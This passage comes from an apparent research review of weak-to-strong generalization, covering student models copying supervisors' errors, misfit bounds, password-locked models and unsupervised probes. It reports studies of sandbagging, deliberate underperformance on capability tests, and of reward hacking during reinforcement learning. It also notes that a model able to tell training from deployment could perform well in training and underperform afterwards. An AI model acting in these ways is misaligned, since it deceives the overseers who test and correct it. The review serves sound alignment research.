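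Now suppose the supervisor gets the 300 longest questions wrong and all the others right. A student can match every label by giving the correct answer to short questions and the opposite answer to long ones. This rule also predicts the supervisor's labels on new questions, so more data reinforces it. A student that learns the rule scores 70%, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is 0. Although the two supervisors are equally accurate, a student can outperform only the one with random errors.

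### Signs of copying in the 2023 experiments

The errors of a small language model lie somewhere between these extremes. One sign that the students in the 2023 experiments learned some of them is the high student-supervisor agreement that Burns and colleagues measured. On a yes-or-no task, two models agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so

agreement − supervisor's accuracy = share of items both get wrong − share only the student gets wrong

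When a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, as often happened after plain fine-tuning, it repeats more of the supervisor's errors than it makes new ones on items the supervisor got right. A student that repeats 200 of the 300 errors in the example and adds 20 of its own scores 78% and agrees with its supervisor on 88% of items. If its 220 errors were independent of the supervisor's, it would agree on only about 61%.

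Shared errors do not prove that the student copied the supervisor, because some questions are hard enough that both models get them wrong. Stronger evidence comes from the student's accuracy, which fell during the first pass over the data when the gap between supervisor and student was large, but typically rose throughout when the gap was small. The student had not yet seen any example twice when its accuracy fell, so it was probably learning something general about how the supervisor errs, not just memorising particular examples.

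On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by 15 points, but developers cannot find that moment without correct answers. They could instead stop when the student best predicts a held-out set of weak labels, though students stopped this way still fell 10 points short of the best result. Weak labels are a poor guide because a student that starts copying the supervisor's errors gets better at predicting those labels. Burns and colleagues add that their best scores may be slightly too high, since they picked the best of several noisy measurements.

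Larger students copied the supervisor less, which surprised the researchers because they had trained every student to match the weak labels and had not stopped training early. The trend was strongest on items the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when they compared the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. They cite similar findings from knowledge distillation, where one model learns from another's output. Stanton and colleagues and Furlanello and colleagues found that models there had trouble fitting each other's predictions even with enough capacity to do so.

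One plausible explanation for the trend is that larger students have difficulty representing a small model's mistakes. Another is that they know more of the correct answers from the start. These experiments can't separate the two.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). It tested them on the 22 language datasets from the original study and a few others. On four datasets, all the models were almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 of the others.

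This confirms the gain but not the overfitting. EleutherAI trained each student for up to three passes over the data, used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop early, and did not report how accuracy against the correct answers changed during training. The original study found overfitting mainly at large gaps between supervisor and student, and the gap here was moderate.

The team tried to reduce overfitting by having the trained student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. Even if the copy imitated these labels perfectly, it would do no worse than the first student, and the team hoped it would do better. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. They also tried dropping the 10% of examples where a simple classifier disagreed most with the weak labels, but this did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that ordinary training may already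 bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Early stopping may also have already prevented most of the copying.

Busbridge and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of overfitting outside the original study, from large-scale distillation of language models. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually made the student overfit to the teacher. The gain then shrank towards zero, even when the student had far more capacity.

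### Supervisors with chosen errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested what happens when a student can easily copy its supervisor. They ran a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 series on the SciQ science questions and recorded its internal activations, which form a long list of numbers for each question. They then trained linear probes on only the first part of the list, with some probes seeing more of it than others. A probe that saw less supervised one that saw more, so the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra numbers.

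Each supervisor learned from 10,000 items with correct answers and then labelled the remaining 13,000. Students trained on these labels were little more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors' labels far more often than those labels were correct. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the training data was limited and the training procedure mildly penalised large weights.

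For comparison, the researchers flipped correct answers at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. They had the same activations as the students trained on the supervisor's labels, and their labels were equally accurate, so the difference between the two groups came from the pattern of the errors.

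The most informative test combined random and systematic errors. The researchers took labels from a probe that saw only 300 numbers per item, then flipped some of the labels at random. A student trained on these labels, which saw the full list of numbers for each item, scored about as well as the original probe because it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

A positive PGR can come entirely from the student removing the supervisor's careless mistakes, which is not the kind of improvement that supervising a superhuman model would require. Suppose fixed misconceptions limit a supervisor to 70% accuracy on a binary task, and careless slips then flip 20% of its labels at random. Its labels are right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A student that removes the slips but keeps every misconception scores 70%. If the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR is about 0.29,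 although it has learned nothing that the supervisor did not already know.

The team also fine-tuned language models on six sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors:

- the ordinary predictions of a weak model
- correct answers with random items flipped
- correct answers with the longest items flipped
- correct answers with the shortest items flipped
- correct answers with the items flipped on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
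- correct answers with the items flipped on which the strong ceiling model was confident and right

The results varied widely, although the accuracy of the labels never changed. Students trained on a weak model's errors often improved at first and then began to reproduce the errors. When the longest items were mislabeled instead, students began reproducing the errors much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training because they could learn from the correct labels but not from the flipped ones. Burns and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient error pattern, such as random noise, makes good results trivial to get. A convincing experiment needs the errors that human supervisors would make.

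In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every prompt with a sentence in which someone gives the weak label as their opinion and asks what the model thinks, so the student could match its training labels by copying them from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. The reported margin on the 0.046 average is larger than the average itself, at 0.108, and the confidence loss still produced a real gain on several tasks.

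The student's knowledge of the tasks had not changed, but this did not prevent it from imitating the supervisor's errors under plain fine-tuning once that was an easier way to match the labels. This is the result the pessimists predict.

The experiment does not show how far PGR will fall with human supervisors. A future model would usually have to predict a person's answer from the question, and it would sometimes be wrong. In this experiment, the training prompts contained the supervisor's opinion, so the student could predict it perfectly without understanding how the supervisor thinks. The test prompts also contained the opinion, so a student that had learned to repeat it could keep doing so. The result is best treated as a worst case. It leaves open whether PGR falls gradually as the student gets better at predicting its supervisor or stays high until those predictions are nearly perfect.

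### Errors that the student cannot fit

Several mathematical results describe when a student must leave some of its supervisor's errors behind. The best known is in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur. It concerns tasks with numerical answers, where error means the average squared difference from the correct answer. Their theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

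where disagreement, which they call misfit, is the average squared difference between the two models' answers. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student could fit its supervisor to within 0.01, the theorem would guarantee only 0.29.

The theorem requires four conditions. Training must minimise squared error. The functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex if the student's internal representation stays fixed and training adjusts only a final linear layer. One function in the set must give the correct answers. Finally, training must find the function in the set closest to the supervisor's answers over all possible inputs, not just a sample.

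In the proof, each function is a point, and the distance between two points measures how much their answers differ. The functions that the student can learn form a convex region that contains the correct function, T. The supervisor, W, may lie outside this region. Training takes the student to S, the point in the region nearest to W. The lines from S to W and from S to T must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from S towards T would stay inside the region, because it is convex, and would end closer to W, so S would not be the nearest point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from W to T is therefore at least the squared distance from W to S plus the squared distance from S to T, which is the inequality above.

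If the student can represent the supervisor exactly, W lies inside the region. The student then ends up at W, so both the disagreement and the gain are zero. This case closely matches the SciQ test in which the student could reproduce its supervisor.

The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet. If the student can only approximate the correct function, with an error of ε, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to √ε. An ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example. Another term accounts for training on a limited sample. The researchers' own results on a dataset of molecular properties show that these terms matter in practice. They trained one student model on labels from eight small supervisors in turn. In all eight cases, the student's actual error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the disagreement, by about 0.04 to 0.17. The simple formula still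 identified the best of the eight students, and across their datasets the gain closely followed the disagreement.

Disagreement is useful only if the student has the better representation of the task. When the researchers swapped the student and supervisor, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger model learned the worse representation.

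Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, which most weak-to-strong experiments use. They also relaxed the convexity condition by letting the student combine several models, with an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. Fine-tuning all of a large network's weights still fits these assumptions less well than training only a final layer.

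In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that even unlimited weak labels and unlabelled data can't always reveal whether a student has dropped its supervisor's errors or its supervisor's correct knowledge. They describe two possible worlds. The supervisor's answers are the same in both, and so are the student's. In each world, the student drops a component of the supervisor's answers that it can't represent. In one, that component is correct, so the student's error rises from 3.25 to 4.25. In the other, it is wrong, and the error falls from 11.25 to 8.25. Only correct labels can distinguish the two worlds, although they show that a limited number may be enough. Their analysis covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, but EleutherAI reached a similar practical conclusion from its varied results. Even if a model generalizes well, developers need a more reliable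 signal than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

For classification, Lang and colleagues give precise conditions under which a student can't copy its supervisor's mistakes without getting similar items wrong. They assume that the student usually gives the same answer to an example and its close neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text. They also assume "expansion", which means that any sizeable set of correctly labelled examples has neighbours among a large enough share of the wrongly labelled ones. If expansion is 0.85, for example, a set containing 60% of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than 51% of the wrongly labelled ones.

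They tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words could learn this rule exactly, and would then do no better than the supervisor. But their student was a linear classifier that used text representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that gives similar representations to texts with similar meanings. The table gives results for the reviews that the supervisor labelled, and the student's error is the worst of five training runs.

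| True sentiment | Measured expansion | Supervisor's error | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones, as the theory predicted from the expansion measurements. This result comes from a single dataset, and Lang and colleagues describe their experiments as limited in scope.

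The supervisor that fails on long questions would do badly on this measure. A paraphrase of a long question is usually long too, so most neighbours of a wrongly labelled question also have wrong labels. The student can then copy the errors without losing accuracy on the correctly labelled questions.

Lang and colleagues' upper bound on the student's error rises as the student disagrees more with the weak labels, whereas the misfit theorem's bound falls. The results are compatible because they cover different sets of students. The misfit theorem assumes the student fits the weak labels as well as it can, so any remaining disagreement is unavoidable. Lang and colleagues' result also covers students that could fit the labels better, and some of those students' disagreements may be new mistakes. Making a student disagree more with its supervisor therefore doesn't reliably improve the student.

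### Errors that the student could fit but does not

A student may also avoid errors that it could learn. Some of a supervisor's errors come from the particular sample of data it was trained on, and another sample would have produced different ones. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's make when the supervisor looks at the car's design and the student looks at the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about design look like random noise to a student that sees only logos, so they average out.

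How much averaging helps depends on the features that the two models share. Suppose the supervisor trains on n examples with correct but noisy labels and uses d_w features, and the student trains on N weak labels and uses d_s features, of which d overlap with the supervisor's. The supervisor's accidental error is proportional to d_w / n, and the student's is roughly proportional to

d / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d) / n

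More weak labels shrink the second part but not the first. With d_w = 100, d_s = 50, d = 20 and N = 5,000, the error falls from 100/n to about 21/n. If all 50 of the student's features overlap with the supervisor's, it falls only to about 51/n. In experiments on estimating age from photographs, Dong and colleagues found that PGR was higher when the overlap was smaller. A student that shares more features with its supervisor learns more of the supervisor's errors. This is one way a future model's close knowledge of people could hurt weak-to-strong generalization.

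Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, can also remove accidental errors. Moniri and Hassani analyse a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, it fits noise in its training data, and the student can correct some of the resulting error with a suitable penalty of its own. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can't outperform it in this way.

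In a second version of their model, pretraining has given the student features that point roughly towards the correct answer. This student can outperform even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its features are good enough. The same is true of their third mechanism, in which the student learns easy features from its supervisor and already has the hard ones from pretraining. They prove this for a single training step and caution that much more training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard features. Only the penalty mechanism works without help from pretraining, and it corrects errors caused by noise but not those caused by misconceptions.

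*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reaches a similar limit by studying when training should stop. It analyses simple networks in which the student learns the parts of a task at different speeds and picks up the supervisor's accidental errors later. Stopping after the student has learned the task but before it picks up these errors can give a large improvement, though different parts of the task may need different stopping times. If the supervisor lacks the capacity to represent part of the task, the student can't recover that part, and even the best stopping time reduces the error by no more than a constant factor.

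Training on more weak labels can have the same effect as training for longer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a student can outperform a supervisor with exactly the same capacity and training method, even without regularization or early stopping. This happens only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because the student learns too little from too few and learns the supervisor's errors from too many. Under some conditions, when the student has more features than its supervisor, the number of features is the limiting factor and additional labels help.

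Regularization has a larger role in the theory than it did in the 2023 experiments. Burns and colleagues tried stronger penalties on the weights, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and restricting how far fine-tuning could change each layer, but none helped much. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at copying them, especially early in training, but no more accurate in the end. The researchers suggest that regularization had little effect because their students were already bad at imitating their supervisors, which left little copying to prevent, and that it might matter more for a student that fits the weak labels well.

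A student that can imitate its supervisor does not necessarily do so. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, construct a case in which the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly and the supervisor's answers are barely better than guesses. The student fits every weak label in its training data and still approaches perfect accuracy on new examples as the problem grows. The weak labels are slightly correlated with the correct answers, and the student amplifies this signal because its features emphasise the correct answer more strongly than the supervisor's do. The student needs enough weak labels to detect the signal, but Wu and Sahai expect it to imitate its supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber its features.

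Wu and Sahai also describe, without proof, a case much closer to imitation saliency. In this case, the student's features emphasize the supervisor's way of answering less than the correct answer but more than everything else. They expect that such a student would eventually learn to imitate its supervisor if it received enough weak labels. The less the features emphasize the supervisor's way of answering, the wider the range of conditions in which the student would still outperform its supervisor.

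## Students that already represent a weaker agent or a human opinion

In an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment, the student is exposed to its supervisor's errors only through the weak labels. Several teams, however, have first trained a strong model to reproduce a weaker agent's behaviour. The model can then give consistently worse answers even before weak supervision begins, much as a future model may already be able to answer as a person would. It also has to work out what the weaker agent would answer, which a student does not need to do when the prompt contains the weak label.

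### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models of this kind for another purpose, to test whether fine-tuning would bring out an ability that ordinary prompts did not. The question matters because developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, and a test is misleading if the model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

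In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a strong pretrained model to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answer when the password was missing or wrong. For programming problems, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model and the weak ones from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The resulting model wrote poor code unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of mistakes in code.

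On tasks that called for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others, and this largely held even when each area had its own password. One proposed interpretation is that correct answers in general stay more salient to the model than correct answers in one subject.

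This fits the elicitation argument, but the demonstrations came from GPT-4 or from reference answers, so they were much better than weak supervision.

### Demonstrations from a weaker model

Greenblatt and colleagues also used demonstrations from Llama 7B, which was stronger than the Pythia model but weaker than the locked model with its password. The students became more accurate than Llama 7B, but they often remained far less accurate than they were with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. The researchers think weak-to-strong generalization is the likely reason the students surpassed Llama 7B, which may have been too hard to imitate completely, errors included. They say the shortfall weakens safety tests like Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

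Having already learned a weaker behaviour therefore did not prevent the student from outperforming its supervisor. However, the student had learned to answer like Pythia, and its supervisor was Llama 7B, so copying Pythia would not have helped it match the supervisor's answers.

An experiment in the appendix comes closer to imitation saliency. The researchers trained some models to imitate the weak model when given no password, the strong model when given password A, and a model of intermediate ability when given password B. They then fine-tuned these models on the intermediate model's answers, so each student had already learned to imitate its supervisor. These students matched the supervisor's accuracy better and faster than ordinary locked models did.

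This is the direction the pessimists predict, but the experiment could hardly have shown a large effect. In an ordinary locked model, accuracy might rise above its final level early in training, then fall back as the model learns to imitate its supervisor. The researchers saw such a rise only in mathematics with Llama 7B as supervisor, and it was small. Giving the student a copy of the supervisor made the rise slightly smaller. The researchers also compared the models' accuracy, not their individual mistakes, and two models with the same accuracy can get different questions wrong.

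When the team fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from the weak model they already imitated, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. This training should have changed almost nothing, since the models gave such answers by default, so the lock may be fragile enough for nearly any further training to loosen it. The researchers tried several fixes and found a robust one only for the multiple-choice task. They calculate that the effect explains only a small part of the gain from good demonstrations, but it could explain more of a modest gain from weak demonstrations.

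### Adding reinforcement learning

People can sometimes recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer and no demonstrations. In one version, the locked model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round.

The method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the model's default answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics when the default answers imitated the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, because the model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Briefly fine-tuning the model on a slightly better model's answers helped a great deal, and worked best when the researchers stopped earlier than accuracy alone would have suggested.

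These rewards were based on the correct answers, which a weak supervisor does not have. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) trained a strong model to underperform on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore its performance using only weaker AI models as supervisors.

According to the plain-language summary of *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor brought out nearly the model's full performance without further training. Demonstrations from a much weaker supervisor fell short, but reinforcement learning afterwards closed the gap. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without doing better work. Ryd and colleagues conclude that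 weak demonstrations break the model's habit of underperforming, and that reinforcement learning can then bring out the rest of its ability.

We can illustrate why the order matters with invented numbers. Suppose a grader approves 80% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. If an underperforming model gets 2 of 100 answers right, the grader will approve about 1.6 correct answers and 14.7 wrong ones, so about 90% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If weak demonstrations first raise the model to 50 correct answers, the grader will approve 40 correct answers and 7.5 wrong ones. Wrong answers then receive only about 16% of the rewards, even though the grader is no more reliable.

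The method works only if the model cannot tell training from deployment, since otherwise it can perform well in training and underperform afterwards.

This result is somewhat encouraging, because a strong model with a well-practised habit of giving worse answers still produced its best work after weaker supervisors trained it. But that habit was easier to break than human simulation would be. A model that deliberately underperforms gives answers that conflict with the demonstrations, so training on the demonstrations pushes it to change. The same training would reinforce a human simulator, because its answers already agree with those of its human supervisors.

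### Reading the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one

A student that imitates a less capable agent may still represent the correct answer in its internal activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob".

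The team wrote a rule for Bob's errors in each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. On addition questions, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 23 + 45 is 78. On science questions, he accepts any answer that appears in the passage provided with the question. He judges a product review positive if it contains a word from a list of positive words. The team fine-tuned eight base models on each set of questions, which gave them 96 quirky models.

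They then trained linear probes on the models' activations for Alice's questions, using Alice's correct answers as labels. A probe could fit these labels equally well by detecting the truth or by detecting what the model is about to output. This resembles the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. Bob's questions distinguish the truth from the model's output, because the model answers them incorrectly.

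The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Chance gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. They also calculated a version of PGR from these scores. Its floor was the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and its ceiling was the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's.

The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type scored 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Probes recovered more of the gap when the base model was more capable. The models therefore still represented the correct answer while giving Bob's.

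Probes on the middle layers of a network usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. The wording of the prompts also affected the results. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average PGR across probe types fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when the researchers varied the prompt style. It recovered to 0.61 when they ended every prompt with the same question about whether a statement was correct.

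Mallen and colleagues trained their main probes on correct labels for questions that people could check. Their results show that the knowledge survives, but not that probes trained on weak labels would find it. They also point out that their experiment does not cover human simulators and similar models. Such a model might always use a process that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on this line of work by training a second persona within the model to report the model's knowledge, instead of using an external probe.

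### Natural and artificial habits

All of these models learned their weaker behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on examples of one particular behaviour. This may change a model only superficially. If a little more training can undo the change, the experiments will make elicitation look easier than it is.

Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small networks that applied a sequence of 32 simple functions to rows of digits. The weak behaviour skipped half of the functions. Some networks learned the password lock from the start of training, while others learned the full task first and the lock later, through fine-tuning. Networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. The researchers note that their main experiments may also be too easy because they specifically trained the strong behaviour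 into each model, which may have made it more salient than an ability that a model acquires naturally and never displays.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found that their activations revealed the subject of the training. It concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training on varied data, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In the quirky models, a "Bob" behaviour that leaves such strong traces may be easier to tell apart from the truth than misconceptions that a model absorbs throughout pretraining. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also observes that tests on narrowly fine-tuned models seem to give an optimistic picture of methods for reading a model's internals.

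The training method can change more than the intended behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares pairs of models that show the same trained behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in how well they hold a conversation. Results from a model damaged by training may not carry over to an undamaged one. The training method had a milder effect on the quirky models. The main experiments on them used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes only limited changes to a model's weights. When the team fine-tuned all the weights instead, the PGR of the best probe type fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

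### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can avoid these problems by using opinions that a model represents without special training. The simplest way is to mention someone's opinion in the prompt. Several experiments have done this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a model knows without using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced CCS, and the paper's first author also led the 2023 weak-to-strong study.

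CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and a linear probe assigns each one a probability of being true, here called p⁺ and p⁻. As *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) explains, the method relies on the idea that truth is consistent in a way that few other features of a model are. If a statement is true, its opposite must be false. Training therefore adjusts the probe to minimise

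(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives the two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but has a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 1 and 0 has zero loss.

The weakness is that many properties besides truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a short proof. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 and 0 when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe.

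The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so the team ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added, and they often sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

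The team then replaced the random words with a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Mentioning her opinion once had little effect on an instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow requests, but repeating it several times gave similar results.

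Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, rather than representing Alice's opinion. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely, because the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the question. It described her as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts. The other two methods mostly gave the right one.

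A probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still available inside the models, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored them. The researchers expect the problem to persist in better methods, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules as knowledge. Pessimists give a similar reason for expecting human opinions to be salient in future students.

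The quirky models seem to give a different result, since CCS probes trained on Alice's easy questions rarely went on to follow Bob's answers. But the truth and the model's output were the same in that training data. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, including Bob's, the share of the gap it recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. CCS did much better when the researchers could first select examples on which the model was truthful.

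### Opinions, politics and toxicity

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) extended these tests to more methods and more realistic data, using Llama 3.1 8B with no training beyond pretraining. Some methods used only prompts, including one in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. Others used probes, including CCS and probes trained on an easier task with correct labels.

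One set of tests used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the model had to identify the correct one. The researchers added a distraction that favoured one solution, chosen at random. In some prompts, a professor agreed with that solution's answer. In others, the researchers added extra punctuation to the solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

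| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| A different tense | Within 2 points of the original |

A method that always followed the professor would score 50%, since he was right only half the time. The comparison shows that a person's opinion interferes more than an arbitrary change to punctuation or tense. The researchers suggest this is because the professor's opinion is more salient to the model, but they did not measure salience separately, so the results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

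The team also used data in which the competing feature was already present. LIAR is a collection of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when it was about factual correctness. The only exceptions were certain ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes.

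Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When asked which comments were sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. The exception was the method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. In both collections, results were good for one question and poor for another on the same text, so the text alone cannot explain the difficulty.

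Combining many probes avoided the political distraction in LIAR but did not solve the problem in Civil Comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a correction for CCS that clusters activations and adjusts each cluster separately to reduce the influence of a distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

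They also found two weaknesses that have less to do with opinions. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, most methods were poor at telling safe commands from malicious ones. The methods were also overconfident about questions with no objective answer. In a mixture of mathematics problems and political claims, the relabelling method came to treat all the liberal claims as correct, even though there was no supervisor to suggest this.

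Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on weak labels, which could change the results considerably. If a supervisor labelled the political statements with 60% accuracy and its errors were unrelated to political leaning, the labels would still favour factual correctness over politics, so training on them could help a student ignore politics. But if the professor in the mathematics prompts supplied the labels, a student that repeated his opinion would match every one of them, so the same kind of training could teach it to follow its supervisor.

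Some evidence comes from real human labels. When Wen and colleagues asked models to identify the gender of a blog's author, prompts containing human annotators' labels did not bring out the models' full ability. It is unclear from this comparison whether the models copied the annotators' misjudgments or were hindered by noisy examples.

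## Whether weak models err as humans do

Burns and colleagues found, using six error patterns, that equally accurate labels can produce very different students. A small model is therefore a good substitute for a human supervisor only if it makes similar mistakes.

They suggested checking this by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest studies use adults with either too little time or modest skill.

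Using a small model in place of human supervisors also changes how the supervisor's errors arise. In a standard experiment, the small model first trains on correct answers to the same task, so its errors are those that remain after this training. People who supervise work beyond their ability will have no correct answers to learn from. The small model is also a single supervisor with one set of tendencies, whereas developers usually collect labels from many people, who may disagree.

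### Hurried workers as supervisors

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used both weak models and humans to supervise student models that write full responses. The supervisors wrote demonstrations for the students to learn from and chose the better response in each pair they were shown.

Most of the experiments used small models as supervisors. One small model learned from correct examples and then wrote demonstrations for new prompts. Another learned to choose between a correct example and a poorer response. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. The largest student was Llama 3 70B.

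Students trained on the demonstrations outperformed the small models that wrote them, but fell well short of students trained on correct demonstrations. Developers would normally use comparisons between responses to improve such a student further. Ye and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO helped little or made the student worse. The student learned the supervisor's mistaken preferences when the penalty was weak, and could not change enough to lose the errors it had learned from the demonstrations when the penalty was strong.

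They proposed using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

1. Split the current demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each half.
2. Have each copy write new responses to the prompts in the half it did not train on. On its own half, it would be likely to repeat mistakes it had memorised.
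3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations where the supervisor prefers the new response. A cap, 15% of the dataset per round in the main experiments, limits the number of changes, and the supervisor's most confident choices take priority.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the revised dataset.

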